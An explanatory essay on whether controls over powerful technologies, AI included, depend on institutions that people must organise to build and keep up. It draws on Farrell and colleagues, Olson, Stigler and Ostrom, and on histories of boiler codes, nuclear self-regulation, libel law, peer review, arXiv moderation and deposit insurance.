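# Whether Governing Powerful Technologies Depends on Institutions That Must Be Continually Maintained

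## The claim, where it comes from, and its terms

Recent writing on artificial intelligence includes the claim that people must organise to build the institutions that keep a powerful technology in check, and that those institutions work only while people maintain them. The governance of a technology means all the ways in which states, firms, professions or social norms steer or limit how it is made and used. For example, libel law restrains publishers, deposit insurance protects savers when a bank fails, and treaties ban whole classes of weapons.

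### The claim in its recent form

The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans made a compact version of the claim in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), published in *Science* in March 2025. They look back at earlier systems that reorganised human knowledge on a large scale. Print, they write, acquired editors, peer review and libel laws. Markets, bureaucracies and democracies acquired election law, deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American securities markets. They write that these institutions worked unevenly, "required continual revision" and came from "concerted and sustained efforts" by people inside and outside the technologies.

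These four sentences near the end are nearly all the article has on the subject, and they include no references or detailed examples. The authors seem to assume the history is familiar. The sentences are also about the past, and applying them to AI relies on the article's main argument, that large AI models belong to the same family as print, markets and bureaucracies.

### Why a language model might belong with markets

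Suppose frost destroys part of a wheat harvest. The price of flour rises, and a baker in another country buys less of it without ever hearing about the frost. The economist Friedrich Hayek, whom Farrell and colleagues follow here, argued that prices work this way throughout an economy. Buyers and producers need not understand how goods are made, because the price summarizes many details in one usable number. The summary loses information. The baker cannot infer the frost from the price, because a dock strike or a new tax could have had the same effect. Farrell and colleagues call such a representation "lossy", meaning that it is incomplete, selective and impossible to invert. Election results and gross domestic product are also lossy.

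A large language model, on their account, does something similar to text. It estimates the probabilities of long sequences of words across an enormous body of human writing, and training produces a compressed approximation of that writing. They liken it to a JPEG, an image format that saves space by discarding detail. A library catalogue also summarises, but it can only point to books. A model can rework what it has absorbed, turning a plain argument into flowery metaphor or ornate prose into plain language, so they group it with markets and bureaucracies as well as libraries. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

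The critic William Cullerne Bown objected to the comparison because a market yields a single number and an election a winner, which is not much like what a language model does. Farrell replied, in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), that bureaucracies produce classification schemes, which people can use for many tasks, as they can a model. The reply seems fair, though it makes the analogy depend mostly on bureaucracy. Other researchers have still classified models this way, and *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) restates the classification with approval. Farrell and his co-authors also deny that large models are best seen as agents, but their claims about libel law and deposit insurance don't depend on that.

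Lossiness matters to the claim about institutions because the facts that a summary leaves out can do harm that its users don't notice. Farrell and colleagues give two examples. Before the financial crisis of 2008, central banks watched a few variables that looked stable and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building. Market prices may also leave out the damage from carbon emissions. A carbon tax can put some of that damage back into the price, but only a state can levy one, so the correction has to come from outside the summarising system. This is probably the closest link between the article's theory and its remarks on institutions, although Farrell and colleagues do not draw it themselves.

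The link applies to fewer technologies than the claim does. The article distinguishes print, markets and large models from steam and electricity, which changed society but are not ways of handling knowledge. Nuclear warheads and refrigerants belong with steam and electricity. If governing them also depends on institutions that must be maintained, the reason cannot be that they are lossy summaries.

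### What the 2026 paper adds

A year later, in *AI as Social Technology*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) defined a social technology as "a systematic means of reorganizing social relationships among human beings". Markets, bureaucracies and democracy fit this definition. They argue that language models do too, because they create a relation between their users and the people who wrote the training texts, even though the user seems to be alone with a machine. The definition shifts attention from information to people, and so to who gains from a given way of simplifying the world.

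Their best example comes from the historian William Cronon's work on nineteenth-century Chicago. A national grain market needed grades so that buyers could order good wheat without looking at it. Because the grades were crude, the owners of grain elevators, who bought and stored farmers' crops, could mix just enough high-quality grain into a poorer lot to raise the whole lot to a higher-priced grade. Farmers felt that the elevator owners were stealing from them, but they had trouble mobilising against a scheme that looked technical and whose unfairness was hard to explain.

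The story supports the claim in one respect, since the farmers' grievance did not by itself produce a remedy. But grain grading was also an institution, and it benefited the people best placed to exploit it. Organised effort can therefore build controls that protect the organisers instead of the public. North (1993), in his Nobel lecture in economics, *Economic Performance through Time*, argues more generally that those with the bargaining power to make formal rules make them to serve their own interests.

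Farrell and Shalizi spend most of their paper on what happens when AI enters bureaucracies. Senior Chinese officials, for example, have judged provincial administrators by economic statistics, and the administrators have learned to doctor the figures. If their superiors turn to reports written by language models, Farrell and Shalizi expect officials will likewise try to influence the text the models use. They expect AI to relieve some of bureaucracy's problems, worsen others and create new ones. This would complicate the upkeep of institutions, because the technology they are supposed to govern would also be used inside them.

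### Older roots

Much of this comes from Herbert Simon, who worked across economics, political science and computer science. Simon treated markets, firms and computer programs as ways for people with limited minds to cope with a complicated world. In a 2010 essay that *Understanding AI as a social technology* quotes at length, Shalizi argued that the "Singularity", the break in history that some writers expect from superhuman AI, has already happened. In his account, it was the industrial revolution, which left behind the vast inhuman systems of markets and bureaucracies.

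This line of thought explains why such systems matter, but it explains less about why the restraints on them need constant maintenance. That idea comes from other sources. The physicist Alvin Weinberg warned in 1972 that nuclear power would demand unusually vigilant and long-lived institutions. In the study of organisations, Lawrence and Suddaby (2006), in *Institutions and Institutional Work*, gave the name "institutional work" to people's deliberate efforts to create, maintain and disrupt institutions. They treat maintenance as a distinct kind of work that requires its own skills.

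### The terms

Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions?*, defines institutions as "systems of established and prevalent social rules that structure social interactions". This definition is broad enough to include money, language and table manners. A somewhat narrower one is more useful for the governance of technology, where an institution is a stable set of rules and practices that governs how people or states act in some domain. It may or may not have an organisation behind it, meaning a body with staff, a budget and a mandate.

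North compared institutions to the rules of a game and organisations to its players. Hodgson objects that firms and ministries have internal rules, so organisations are themselves a kind of institution, and he reports that North essentially accepted this in letters to him. The objection is sound, but the distinction is still worth keeping because the rules and the body that enforces them can fail at different times.

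In an imaginary town, the law requires clean kitchens, and a dozen inspectors visit restaurants and fine the dirty ones. The inspectorate is the organisation. The institution is the whole practice, in which cooks clean, inspectors visit, offenders pay fines and customers trust that the food is safe. Now the council stops replacing inspectors who retire, until none are left. At first little changes, because the cooks keep their habits. Then one restaurant realises that no one is coming, saves money on cleaning and undercuts its neighbours, and some of them follow. Ten years later the practice has disappeared, even though the law has not changed.

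Decay is the loss of an institution's effect, whether or not the institution still exists on paper. Hodgson writes, "Ignored laws are not rules." On his account, a new law becomes a rule only after enforcement has made compliance customary, and powers may lapse if nobody exercises them often enough.

Upkeep is the continuing work that keeps an institution effective. It takes money, skilled people, enforcement, revision of the rules and renewal of political support. In the town, it would include paying the inspectors' wages and amending the law once restaurants start cooking for delivery in warehouses that the old law does not cover. If upkeep meant simply "whatever keeps an institution effective", the claim that institutions decay without upkeep would be true by definition. Upkeep therefore has to be measurable separately from its results, in budgets, filled posts, inspections, prosecutions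 and amendments.

Governance has a second meaning in this literature. Farrell's *AI as Governance* (2025) applies the word to markets, bureaucracies and democracy themselves, as large systems that turn complex information into simplified representations and use these to coordinate people. In that sense, AI might become a form of governance. In the more usual sense, people govern a technology, and a market can be either something they govern or a means of governing. Deposit insurance helps to govern banking markets, and a market in liability insurance may help to govern a dangerous machine by making it expensive to run.

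### The argument in three premises

Set out as an argument, the claim runs like this:

- Controls on powerful technologies come about through organised effort.
- Few of these controls hold by themselves once they exist.
- Controls that do not hold by themselves decay without upkeep.
- Therefore, keeping powerful technologies in check depends on institutions that people organise to build and then keep working.

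Farrell and colleagues explicitly state only the premise about organised effort. Their phrase about continual revision suggests the other two but doesn't state them, because an institution can need revising without being about to decay. For example, a libel law that predates the internet may still deter newspapers.

The premises about holding and decaying are distinct, though easy to confuse. A control holds by itself when the parties have their own reasons to keep to it, even without enforcement. Hodgson's example is driving on the same side of the road as everyone else, where a driver who breaks the rule is in immediate danger. Speed limits are different, because many drivers gain by breaking them. But a rule that people have reason to break can outlast its enforcement. Hodgson puts great weight on habit, and argues that institutions shape the expectations and even the wishes of the people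 who live under them, which gives institutions "strong self-reinforcing and self-perpetuating characteristics". The premise about decay therefore depends on habit eventually fading. How long that takes matters a good deal in practice, because a food law that people kept obeying for fifty years after inspections ended would be, for most purposes, as good as one that needed no inspectors.

### A strong reading and a weak one

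The claim can be read strongly, to mean that no powerful technology stays in check without institutions that people build and maintain, or weakly, to mean that such institutions are usually needed and controls that last without upkeep are exceptions. The premises as stated support only the weak reading, because if "few" controls hold by themselves, some still might. The strong reading would require that none do, and also that only institutions can keep a powerful technology in check.

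The strong reading would be refuted by one good counterexample: a technology capable of serious harm that stayed in check for a long time without anyone funding, staffing, enforcing or revising anything to keep it so. A design change that permanently removed the danger might qualify, as might a standoff in which each side held back purely out of self-interest. A defender could reply that mutual fear or an engineering habit is also an institution, and Hodgson's wide definition gives that reply some support. But the reply protects the claim only by counting any restraint as an institution, which removes the requirement for organised upkeep.

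One exception proves little against the weak reading, so the evidence would have to come from many cases. The reading would be doubtful if most controls, across a fair sample of technologies, kept their effect for decades after their money, staff and enforcement had dwindled. It would be equally doubtful if well-maintained institutions decayed about as often as neglected ones, since upkeep would then make no difference. The wording in *Science* fits the weak reading better than the strong one, because Farrell and his co-authors describe institutions of "varied effectiveness" and do not argue that nothing else could have worked. Even on the weak reading, though, anyone who proposes a control and expects it to run without further expense bears the burden of proof.

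Evidence of this sort is hard to collect. Historians tend to write about institutions when they are founded or when they fail, and a convention that works without incident leaves few records, so the known cases may exaggerate how much maintenance institutions need. Cause and effect are also easy to confuse. The council in the imaginary town may have let its inspectors go because better refrigeration had already made food safer, in which case their departure did little harm. Or voters may have stopped caring about food safety years earlier, in which case the loss of the inspectors was a symptom of a decline that began with the voters.

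## Why controls on a technology need organised effort

When a technology endangers many people, they all have a reason to want it controlled. The economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that a shared interest like this is usually not enough to make people act. Unless a group is small, or someone can coerce its members or reward them separately, self-interested people will not act for the group, even when they all agree on what would be good for it. If Olson is right, the premise that controls come about through organised effort matters, because a shared danger will not usually produce that effort by itself.

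### A thousand people and one firm

Suppose a rule that makes a machine safer would be worth $10,000 to each of the 1,000 people who live or work near it, or $10 million in total. Getting the rule passed takes a $50,000 campaign. Together they would gain 200 times what they spent, but nobody will pay $50,000 alone to receive $10,000. If they shared the cost equally, each would owe only $50. But each can reason that the rule will protect them whether or not they pay, and that the campaign won't fail without their $50.

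Meanwhile, the machine's manufacturer would lose $4 million if the rule passed. It can hire a lobbyist without anyone else's agreement, and this would be worth the money even if the lobbyist cost many times $50,000. The rule would probably fail, even though it would do $6 million more good than harm.

Olson calls a benefit like this rule a public or collective good, because nobody can feasibly keep it from one member of the group while others enjoy it. People also act out of loyalty or conviction, but Olson uses the example of the nation state to argue that these motives are not enough to provide such a good. Patriotism is about as strong a motive as any organisation can call on, yet no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions.

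Larger groups do worse for several reasons, and the effects add up. Each member's share of the benefit is smaller, so a few members are less likely to have enough at stake to pay for everyone. Finding the members, bargaining with them and running an organisation also costs more. If the $10 million belonged to 20 hospitals instead, each would have $500,000 at stake, and any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. Olson calls such a group "privileged". The 1,000 neighbours are a "latent" group, which acts only if someone supplies "selective incentives", rewards or penalties that depend on whether each person contributes.

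Olson accepted that altruistic people might sometimes act together anyway, but he thought this rarely mattered in practice and considered his theory of little use for religious and philanthropic groups. This is a gap here, since some people campaign against dangerous technologies without expecting personal gain. The theory is better at explaining why so few people do this than why anyone does.

### Why industries often get the rules they want

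In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler applied similar reasoning to the state. Governments can tax and compel, and an industry can profit from those powers through subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on rival products and fixed prices. Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and is the main beneficiary of it.

Stigler argues that voters put up with this because voting expresses preferences much less precisely than shopping does. A traveller who prefers trains can buy a train ticket, but a vote covers every issue at once, and it isn't worth an ordinary voter's time to study a subsidy that costs each household very little. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten well-funded enemies, and the support of everyone who disliked one of those favours is not enough to keep that politician in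 office.

Stigler's best evidence comes from state limits on the size and weight of trucks, which every American state had by the early 1930s. The railroads were losing short-haul business to trucks and wanted the limits to be strict. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where rail hauls were longer and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. The pattern was fairly clear for four-wheel trucks and weaker for six-wheel ones. He also examined when states began to license eleven occupations, but more than half of those estimates were statistically insignificant, and he conceded that the results were not robust.

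This evidence supports a weaker claim than Stigler's famous thesis. The railroads did worse where farmers had a strong interest in trucks. Veterinarians, whose customers were livestock farmers, obtained licensing later in states with a lot of livestock. Industries seem to get their way mainly when nobody else has organised. The complaint that Stigler "overclaims", made in a ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary, is reasonable. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now identify it with the idea. Describing capture as decay implies that an institution once served the public, but Stigler thought most regulation favoured industry from the start.

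Olson argued that a single industry may have only a few dozen firms, but business as a whole is a latent group, meaning one too large to organise easily. He observed that particular industries won tariffs and tax loopholes while business in general failed to stop progressive taxation and welfare laws. A safety rule that falls on one industry should therefore meet stiffer resistance than one that spreads its costs across the economy.

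Firms may also favour a safety rule. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman softened Stigler's thesis while keeping much of it. Proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can bear the cost more easily than small innovators. The American banking reforms of 2010 likewise drove out many smaller banks. A control can thus have organised backers inside the industry it restrains, and reduced competition is then one drawback of the protection the public receives.

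### How scattered people win anyway

People who each have little at stake do sometimes beat a concentrated industry. Olson's theory explains some of these victories, because a group already organised for another purpose does not have to organise from scratch. American doctors joined their medical association partly for its journals and its help with malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product. Similarly, a union that workers joined for better wages, or a society of engineers, can campaign for safer machines.

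Disasters make people easier to persuade. Thousands of steam boilers exploded in the United States and Europe during the nineteenth century, but most of the explosions drew only local attention. According to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Engineering History*, no American state had a legal code for boilers. In March 1905, a boiler explosion levelled the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. A five-person board then drafted a short set of rules, which the state legislature endorsed. Similarly, deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission followed a financial disaster.

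Politicians can supply the effort too, since a popular cause may win them votes or office. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes how electric utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and a joint committee of Congress long ran American nuclear policy to their mutual benefit, until new civil society groups and entrepreneurial politicians broke up the arrangement. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* adds that activists who opposed the Diablo Canyon and Seabrook reactors had to learn the technical faults of each plant and the regulatory law. Gaining such expertise takes a lot of effort, and most people who live near a reactor will never do it.

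Courts also change people's incentives to act. A worker with a $200,000 injury claim has reason to sue whatever the other 999 people do, and the judgment may lead the manufacturer to fix the machine for everyone. Lawsuits work much less well when the harm is slow, hard to trace, or small for each victim.

### Boilers and the case for spontaneous order

So far the argument has assumed that a control must come from a campaign for a public rule. Someone who follows Hayek would question that. Customs can grow up as prices do, with nobody in charge, and an official who writes one rule for everyone lacks the local knowledge of the people who must follow it. On this view liability gives owners a reason to prevent accidents, insurers put a price on danger, and good standards spread because they save money. (Hayek was no enemy of Olson's argument, incidentally. He arranged the German translation of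 the book and wrote a foreword for it.)

The early history of boilers fits this view well. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company was founded in 1866. According to Brennan, in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, it developed boiler standards in 1888, and the manufacturers' association adopted them a year later, long before any state had a legal code. Olson's theory can explain why. An insurer that must pay for explosions combines many small risks into one large stake, which gives it the same reason to act that the manufacturer has in the imaginary example, but in favour of safety.

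Controls on electrical equipment and the internet, like those on boilers, have relied on organised effort. Fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s. Volunteers in the Internet Engineering Task Force write many of the internet's technical standards, and manufacturers follow them largely because a device that departs from them may not work with others. That incentive is powerful, but it does not ensure safety, because an unsafe device can still be compatible with others.

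The later history of boilers fits less well. The disaster at Brockton came 17 years after the Hartford standards. In 1911 ASME set up a committee of members from insurance, universities, steelmaking and boiler manufacture to write a fuller code. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports that some manufacturers opposed limits on steam pressure and several railroad managers wanted different inspection requirements. The first edition, published in 1915, had 114 small pages. By 2001 the code had more than 16,000 pages, and over 800 volunteers were working on it at any one time.

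The code was private, but ASME reported in the early 2000s that 49 states and every Canadian province had adopted parts of it by law. Before the states coordinated, a manufacturer might have to satisfy each of them separately, and one official recalled seeing a boiler with 22 stamps on it. In 1919 state inspectors formed a National Board to agree on a single stamp, and one of its leaders described it as the "enforcement body" of the ASME committee. By 1924, 338 inspectors held commissions from the Board.

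ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code outstanding. But ASME has an interest in the code's reputation, and boilers were also improving for other reasons, as steel replaced wrought iron and X-rays revealed bad welds. Still, the engineers who wrote the code evidently thought insurance and voluntary standards had not been enough.

### Reactor operators who police each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is probably the best example of an industry policing itself. American utilities founded it in 1979, within nine months of the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. Its teams inspect plants, grade them and press company boards to correct faults. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the head of the federal regulator,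 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as saying that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

The title of Rees's study of this system, *Hostages of Each Other*, suggests that competitors would submit to it because a serious accident at one plant could ruin them all. The commentator Jack Devanney gives a more specific reason, which supports the market side of the argument. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability, reactor owners in effect insure one another, and after Three Mile Island they realised that they might have to pay for each other's accidents. He writes that no statute or executive order created INPO, but that a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

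In Olson's terms, the utilities were an "intermediate" group, in which no member would pay for everything but there were few enough members to notice who was shirking. Insurance supplied the selective incentive, but the arrangement still took work. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and it emerged with more authority after a review by senior executives. James Ellis, who once ran INPO, lists its independence from its members among the reasons it succeeds.

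The government was also involved. Congress had passed the liability law, and Claims Journal (2010) reports that a panel appointed by President Carter had recommended a body like INPO. An industry account published by the National Academies attributes the recommendation to an industry committee, and both may be right. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling in 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, its co-chairman said that the body would supplement strong federal regulation.

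Camacho cites research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that credited INPO with fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full output. Federal regulation also changed after 1979, however, so INPO's separate contribution to safety is hard to measure. New reactor companies may provide a more direct test. As of April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join, while an adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. Meanwhile, the federal regulator planned fewer inspections, partly citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. INPO's success may not extend to the newcomers if it depended on a small group with a shared memory of Three Mile Island.

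### What Ostrom found in fisheries and forests

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who manage fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems. These are common-pool resources, meaning it is hard to keep users out and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. Ostrom found communities that had managed such resources for a very long time without government control or private ownership. Until the 1980s many scholars had recommended one or the other because they presumed that users could not organise themselves. The communities' detailed rules varied widely, but in *Governing the Commons* (1990) Ostrom proposed eight "design principles" that the durable systems shared.

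Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the principles against 77 cases coded from 91 later studies. They split three of the principles into two parts each. For each case, they assessed which principles the community met and whether it had managed its resource well over the long term. A case fits a principle if the community met it and succeeded, or didn't meet it and failed.

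| Design principle | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | 53 | 10 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource itself | 29 | 13 |
| Rules on use suit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| Users' benefits are in proportion to their contributions | 20 | 2 |
| Most users can take part in changing the rules | 36 | 13 |
| Monitors are present | 50 | 13 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 |
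| Penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence | 25 | 11 |
| Users can resolve disputes quickly and cheaply | 32 | 10 |
| Government respects users' right to make rules | 35 | 16 |
| Local bodies sit within larger ones | 34 | 17 |

The totals differ because many studies did not mention every principle. Fitting cases outnumber the others at least two to one in every row, and only the last principle missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. Of 29 successful communities, 27 had accountable monitors, compared with one of nine failures. In one forest in Nepal, for example, users hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. In another, local authorities paid the guards, the users did not oversee them, and people were beginning to take too much timber.

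These are correlations, and in some cases cause and effect may be reversed. One study of Indian forests found guards in the worse forests, apparently because villagers hired them once a forest was already in poor condition. Some critics also think the principles overemphasise formal rules. In a Zimbabwean district, people preferred to spend their time negotiating a consensus over water rather than imposing sanctions. But the review did not find that researchers who set out to test the principles favoured them, and their studies were, if anything, slightly less supportive than those that addressed the principles only indirectly.

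Ostrom's work refutes the old belief that people who share a resource cannot manage it without a government or an owner. It is weaker evidence against Olson, who expected small groups to do better than large ones. It also applies only partly to technology. Fishers who make rules for a fishery depend on the fish themselves, whereas a boiler can kill people who neither own it nor have any say in how it is run. Cox and colleagues did not test large systems and were unsure whether Ostrom's principles apply to them. INPO resembles one of Ostrom's communities in that its membership is limited, its inspectors come partly from fellow operators, and it increases pressure on a plant that does not improve, but the people who live near the reactors are not members.

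### Institutions without a state to run them

These cases show that a state need not design or run a control, but they are much weaker evidence that controls appear without organised effort. ASME's volunteers spent decades on the boiler code, utilities pay for INPO and lend it staff, and Nepalese villagers paid their guards. As a Hayekian might reply, nobody planned the overall pattern of insurers, codes and inspectors, but somebody still had to set up each part.

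Hartford is the nearest thing to a counterexample. The people at risk from boilers did not have to organise, because a company saw a profit in inspecting the boilers. A company is an organisation, so the premise is still literally true, but it rules out very little if every business venture counts as organised effort. A more informative claim is that a control protecting many scattered people appears only when someone has sufficient reason to take on the work and expense of creating it. That reason may be a large financial stake, as with an insurer, a politician's ambition, or conviction, but it is seldom the small benefit that each protected person receives.

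The state's most common contribution was compulsion. A voluntary code does not bind a manufacturer that ignores it, and INPO cannot inspect a start-up that declines to join. South Carolina passed its boiler law only in 2005, ninety years after ASME first published the code, and required the regulations to follow nationally accepted engineering standards. Even Ostrom's communities did better when governments respected their right to make rules, and insurers had more losses to worry about because courts made owners pay for accidents.

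Private controls also tend to guard against the losses their founders would otherwise bear. Hartford had a reason to prevent explosions it would have to pay for, and INPO's members have a reason to prevent accidents that would threaten their own reactors. Such controls address harm to outsiders only as far as liability, politics or conscience makes it matter to the firms behind them, and the same is true of the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves.

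## How print, markets and elections came to be governed

Farrell and colleagues' examples from print, markets and elections differ greatly from boilers and reactors, and their histories support the claim to different degrees. American banking and voting laws came out of hard, organised fights, and their supporters have had to keep fighting for them. But editors appeared because publishers found them useful, and libel law grew out of many separate disputes.

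### Licensing, libel and editors

England's main early control on print was censorship. Under an Act of 1662, nobody could lawfully print a book until an official licenser had approved it. The Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, searched for illegal presses, and in return its members had a near-monopoly. The Act was temporary, so Parliament had to keep renewing it. It lapsed in 1679, Parliament revived it in 1685, and it lapsed for good in 1695 when the House of Commons declined to renew it.

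The philosopher John Locke had written a memorandum against the Act, and his friend Edward Clarke argued against it in the Commons. The Commons complained to the House of Lords about the Stationers' monopoly, the licensers' fees, searches of private houses and imported books stuck at the customs house, but said very little about freedom of thought. Many members wanted a better licensing law and introduced several bills over the next few years, but none passed. Censorship before publication therefore ended partly because of a campaign against a monopoly and partly because Parliament never agreed on a replacement. This is a clear case of a control that ended because it was not renewed, but few people now regret its loss, so the fact that an institution needs upkeep does not mean it deserves it.

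The government then relied more on punishing printers after publication. In 1605 the Court of Star Chamber had ruled that libelling an official was a crime even if the libel was true, and the ordinary courts kept the doctrine after Parliament abolished Star Chamber in 1641. Judges in these trials let juries decide little more than whether the defendant had published the words. For roughly two centuries, this branch of libel law mostly protected powerful people from criticism in print. In 1792 Parliament let juries decide the whole question of guilt, and in 1843 it allowed defendants to plead that the words were true and that publishing them benefited the public.

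Private libel law, by contrast, developed without an organised campaign, though revising it later took one. A merchant whom a pamphlet called a thief had reason enough to sue alone, and judges built up the law one case at a time. Their work lasted well, but some of it needed revision. In 1848 the Duke of Brunswick sent a servant to buy a newspaper that had insulted him 17 years earlier, and the court held that this sale was a fresh publication for which he could sue. The rule did little harm while back issues sat in storerooms, but once newspapers put their archives online, every download could restart the time limit for suing. Parliament changed the rule for England and Wales in 2013, more than 160 years after judges made it, following a campaign by English PEN, Index on Censorship and Sense About Science, three groups that defend writers or scientists.

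Editors came about through commercial interest rather than a campaign. Henry Oldenburg, the first editor of a scientific journal in English, started the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665 as a private venture and hoped to make money from it. Newspaper owners later hired editors because readers would pay for a paper they trusted and because losing a libel suit was expensive. But a control that depends on revenue is vulnerable when revenue falls. The Pew Research Center found that American newspapers cut their newsroom staff by more than half between 2008 and 2020, as advertisers moved online.

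### Peer review and the flood of papers

Peer review, in which other experts judge a paper before a journal accepts it, is much younger than most scientists assume. The historian Alex Csiszar traces it to the Royal Society in 1831, when the scientist William Whewell proposed that the Society commission written reports on the papers it received. Whewell wanted to publish the reports to draw attention to new science. The first two referees, Whewell and his colleague John Lubbock, disagreed about what a report was for. Whewell wanted to explain why the paper mattered, while Lubbock wanted the author to fix its mistakes.

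Other journals were slow to follow. Albert Einstein withdrew a paper from an American journal in 1936, annoyed that the editor had shown it to a referee, and *Nature* did not require outside referees until 1973. The historian Melinda Baldwin traces the view that peer review is essential to the 1970s, when members of Congress attacked National Science Foundation grants and wanted more say over them. Scientists replied that expert review already guaranteed the quality of the work. On her account, peer review had been a professional habit for well over a century before scientists made a concerted effort to present it as a mark of good science, and they did so to protect their public money and independence as well as the public.

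AI has since shown how much scientific screening depended on papers being hard to write. Researchers post papers on the server arXiv without waiting for a journal. arXiv does not referee them, but volunteer moderators check that each one is plausible research in the right field. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and that moderators restricted the few people who went well beyond it. Nobody had set or maintained that limit, which held until language models removed it.

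The server received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Data & Society, a research institute, put the figure for September 2025 at 26,000, so submissions grew by roughly a quarter in one year and by more than half in the next. Staff and moderators received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026, more than one for every five papers. The papers also became harder to judge. Moderators used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day and treat good prose as a sign of good work, but a fluent, empty paper may now look sound until someone reads it closely.

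In July 2026, CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors who submitted unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist, risked a year's suspension. On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris called the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv worked out better practice and improved its tools. The blogger telescoper (2026) immediately pointed out that members of a large collaboration can get round the limit by taking turns to submit, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper.

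Submissions then rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is weak evidence that the cap failed, because the total might have been higher without it. But the cap can only restrain people who would otherwise submit three or more papers a month. If most of the growth comes from researchers who used to write one paper a year and now write four, the cap will do little to slow it. Volunteers still have to read the papers, and their number does not double every two years.

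### How the crash of 1929 produced two institutions

American financial regulation fits the claim much better. Around 9,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933, and many depositors lost their savings. A Senate committee began investigating Wall Street in 1932, with little result. In January 1933 it hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, who questioned leading bankers in public. Pecora showed that National City Bank had sold customers risky Latin American bonds while concealing what it knew about them. He also showed that the bank's chairman, Charles Mitchell, had avoided income tax by selling shares to his wife at a loss, and Mitchell resigned within days.

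In May 1933 Congress passed a law on the sale of new securities, and in June it passed a banking law that included deposit insurance. A year later, less than five years after the 1929 crash, it passed the law that created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Richard Whitney, the president of the New York Stock Exchange, led a large lobbying campaign against the SEC bill and lost. In 1938 he went to prison for embezzlement, which made it easier for the commission to reform the exchange.

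Deposit insurance took longer. The federal government promises to repay depositors up to a limit if their bank fails, so they have no reason to rush to withdraw their money when they hear a rumour. Members of Congress had introduced about 150 bills for such a scheme since 1886. The American Bankers Association fought it, and President Roosevelt also opposed it. Its most persistent supporters were small single-office banks, which expected to lose customers to larger rivals unless the government guaranteed everyone's deposits. The economists Charles Calomiris and Eugene White argue that the scheme was special-interest legislation that kept failing until the banking crisis turned it into a popular cause. If they are right, the campaign for deposit insurance was a concerted effort, but a commercial interest sustained it for most of those fifty years.

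The insurance worked. Only nine insured banks failed in 1934, after about 4,000 banks had failed the year before. It has also needed steady maintenance. Congress has raised the limit from $2,500 to $250,000, banks pay premiums, and examiners check that banks are not taking excessive risks with deposits the government has guaranteed. The savings and loan industry, which mostly made home loans, had its own federal insurer. In the 1980s Congress loosened the industry's rules, and regulators let many insolvent institutions stay open. The insurer went bankrupt, Congress abolished it in 1989, and taxpayers paid about $124 billion. The two insurers had nearly the same design, and weaker supervision was a large part of why the second one failed, although savings institutions were also more exposed when interest rates rose.

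### What deposit insurance did not cover

Suppose a company has $50 million in cash that it will need next week. Deposit insurance would cover little of this if the company kept it in a bank. The company can instead lend the money overnight to an investment bank, which hands over bonds as security, or put it in a money market fund, which makes such short-term loans on behalf of many investors. The investment bank uses the cash to hold mortgages and other assets that it cannot sell quickly. It renews the loan every day, and this works until the lenders become nervous and want their cash back at once.

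This is effectively banking, and it is exposed to the same runs. By 2007 it had grown to rival the insured banks. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and a money market fund that had lent to it could no longer repay its investors in full. Investors then pulled their money out of similar funds until the Treasury guaranteed them. Insured depositors mostly left their money where it was. The 1933 law still did what lawmakers had intended, but much of the danger had moved to places they had not foreseen, a good example of drift.

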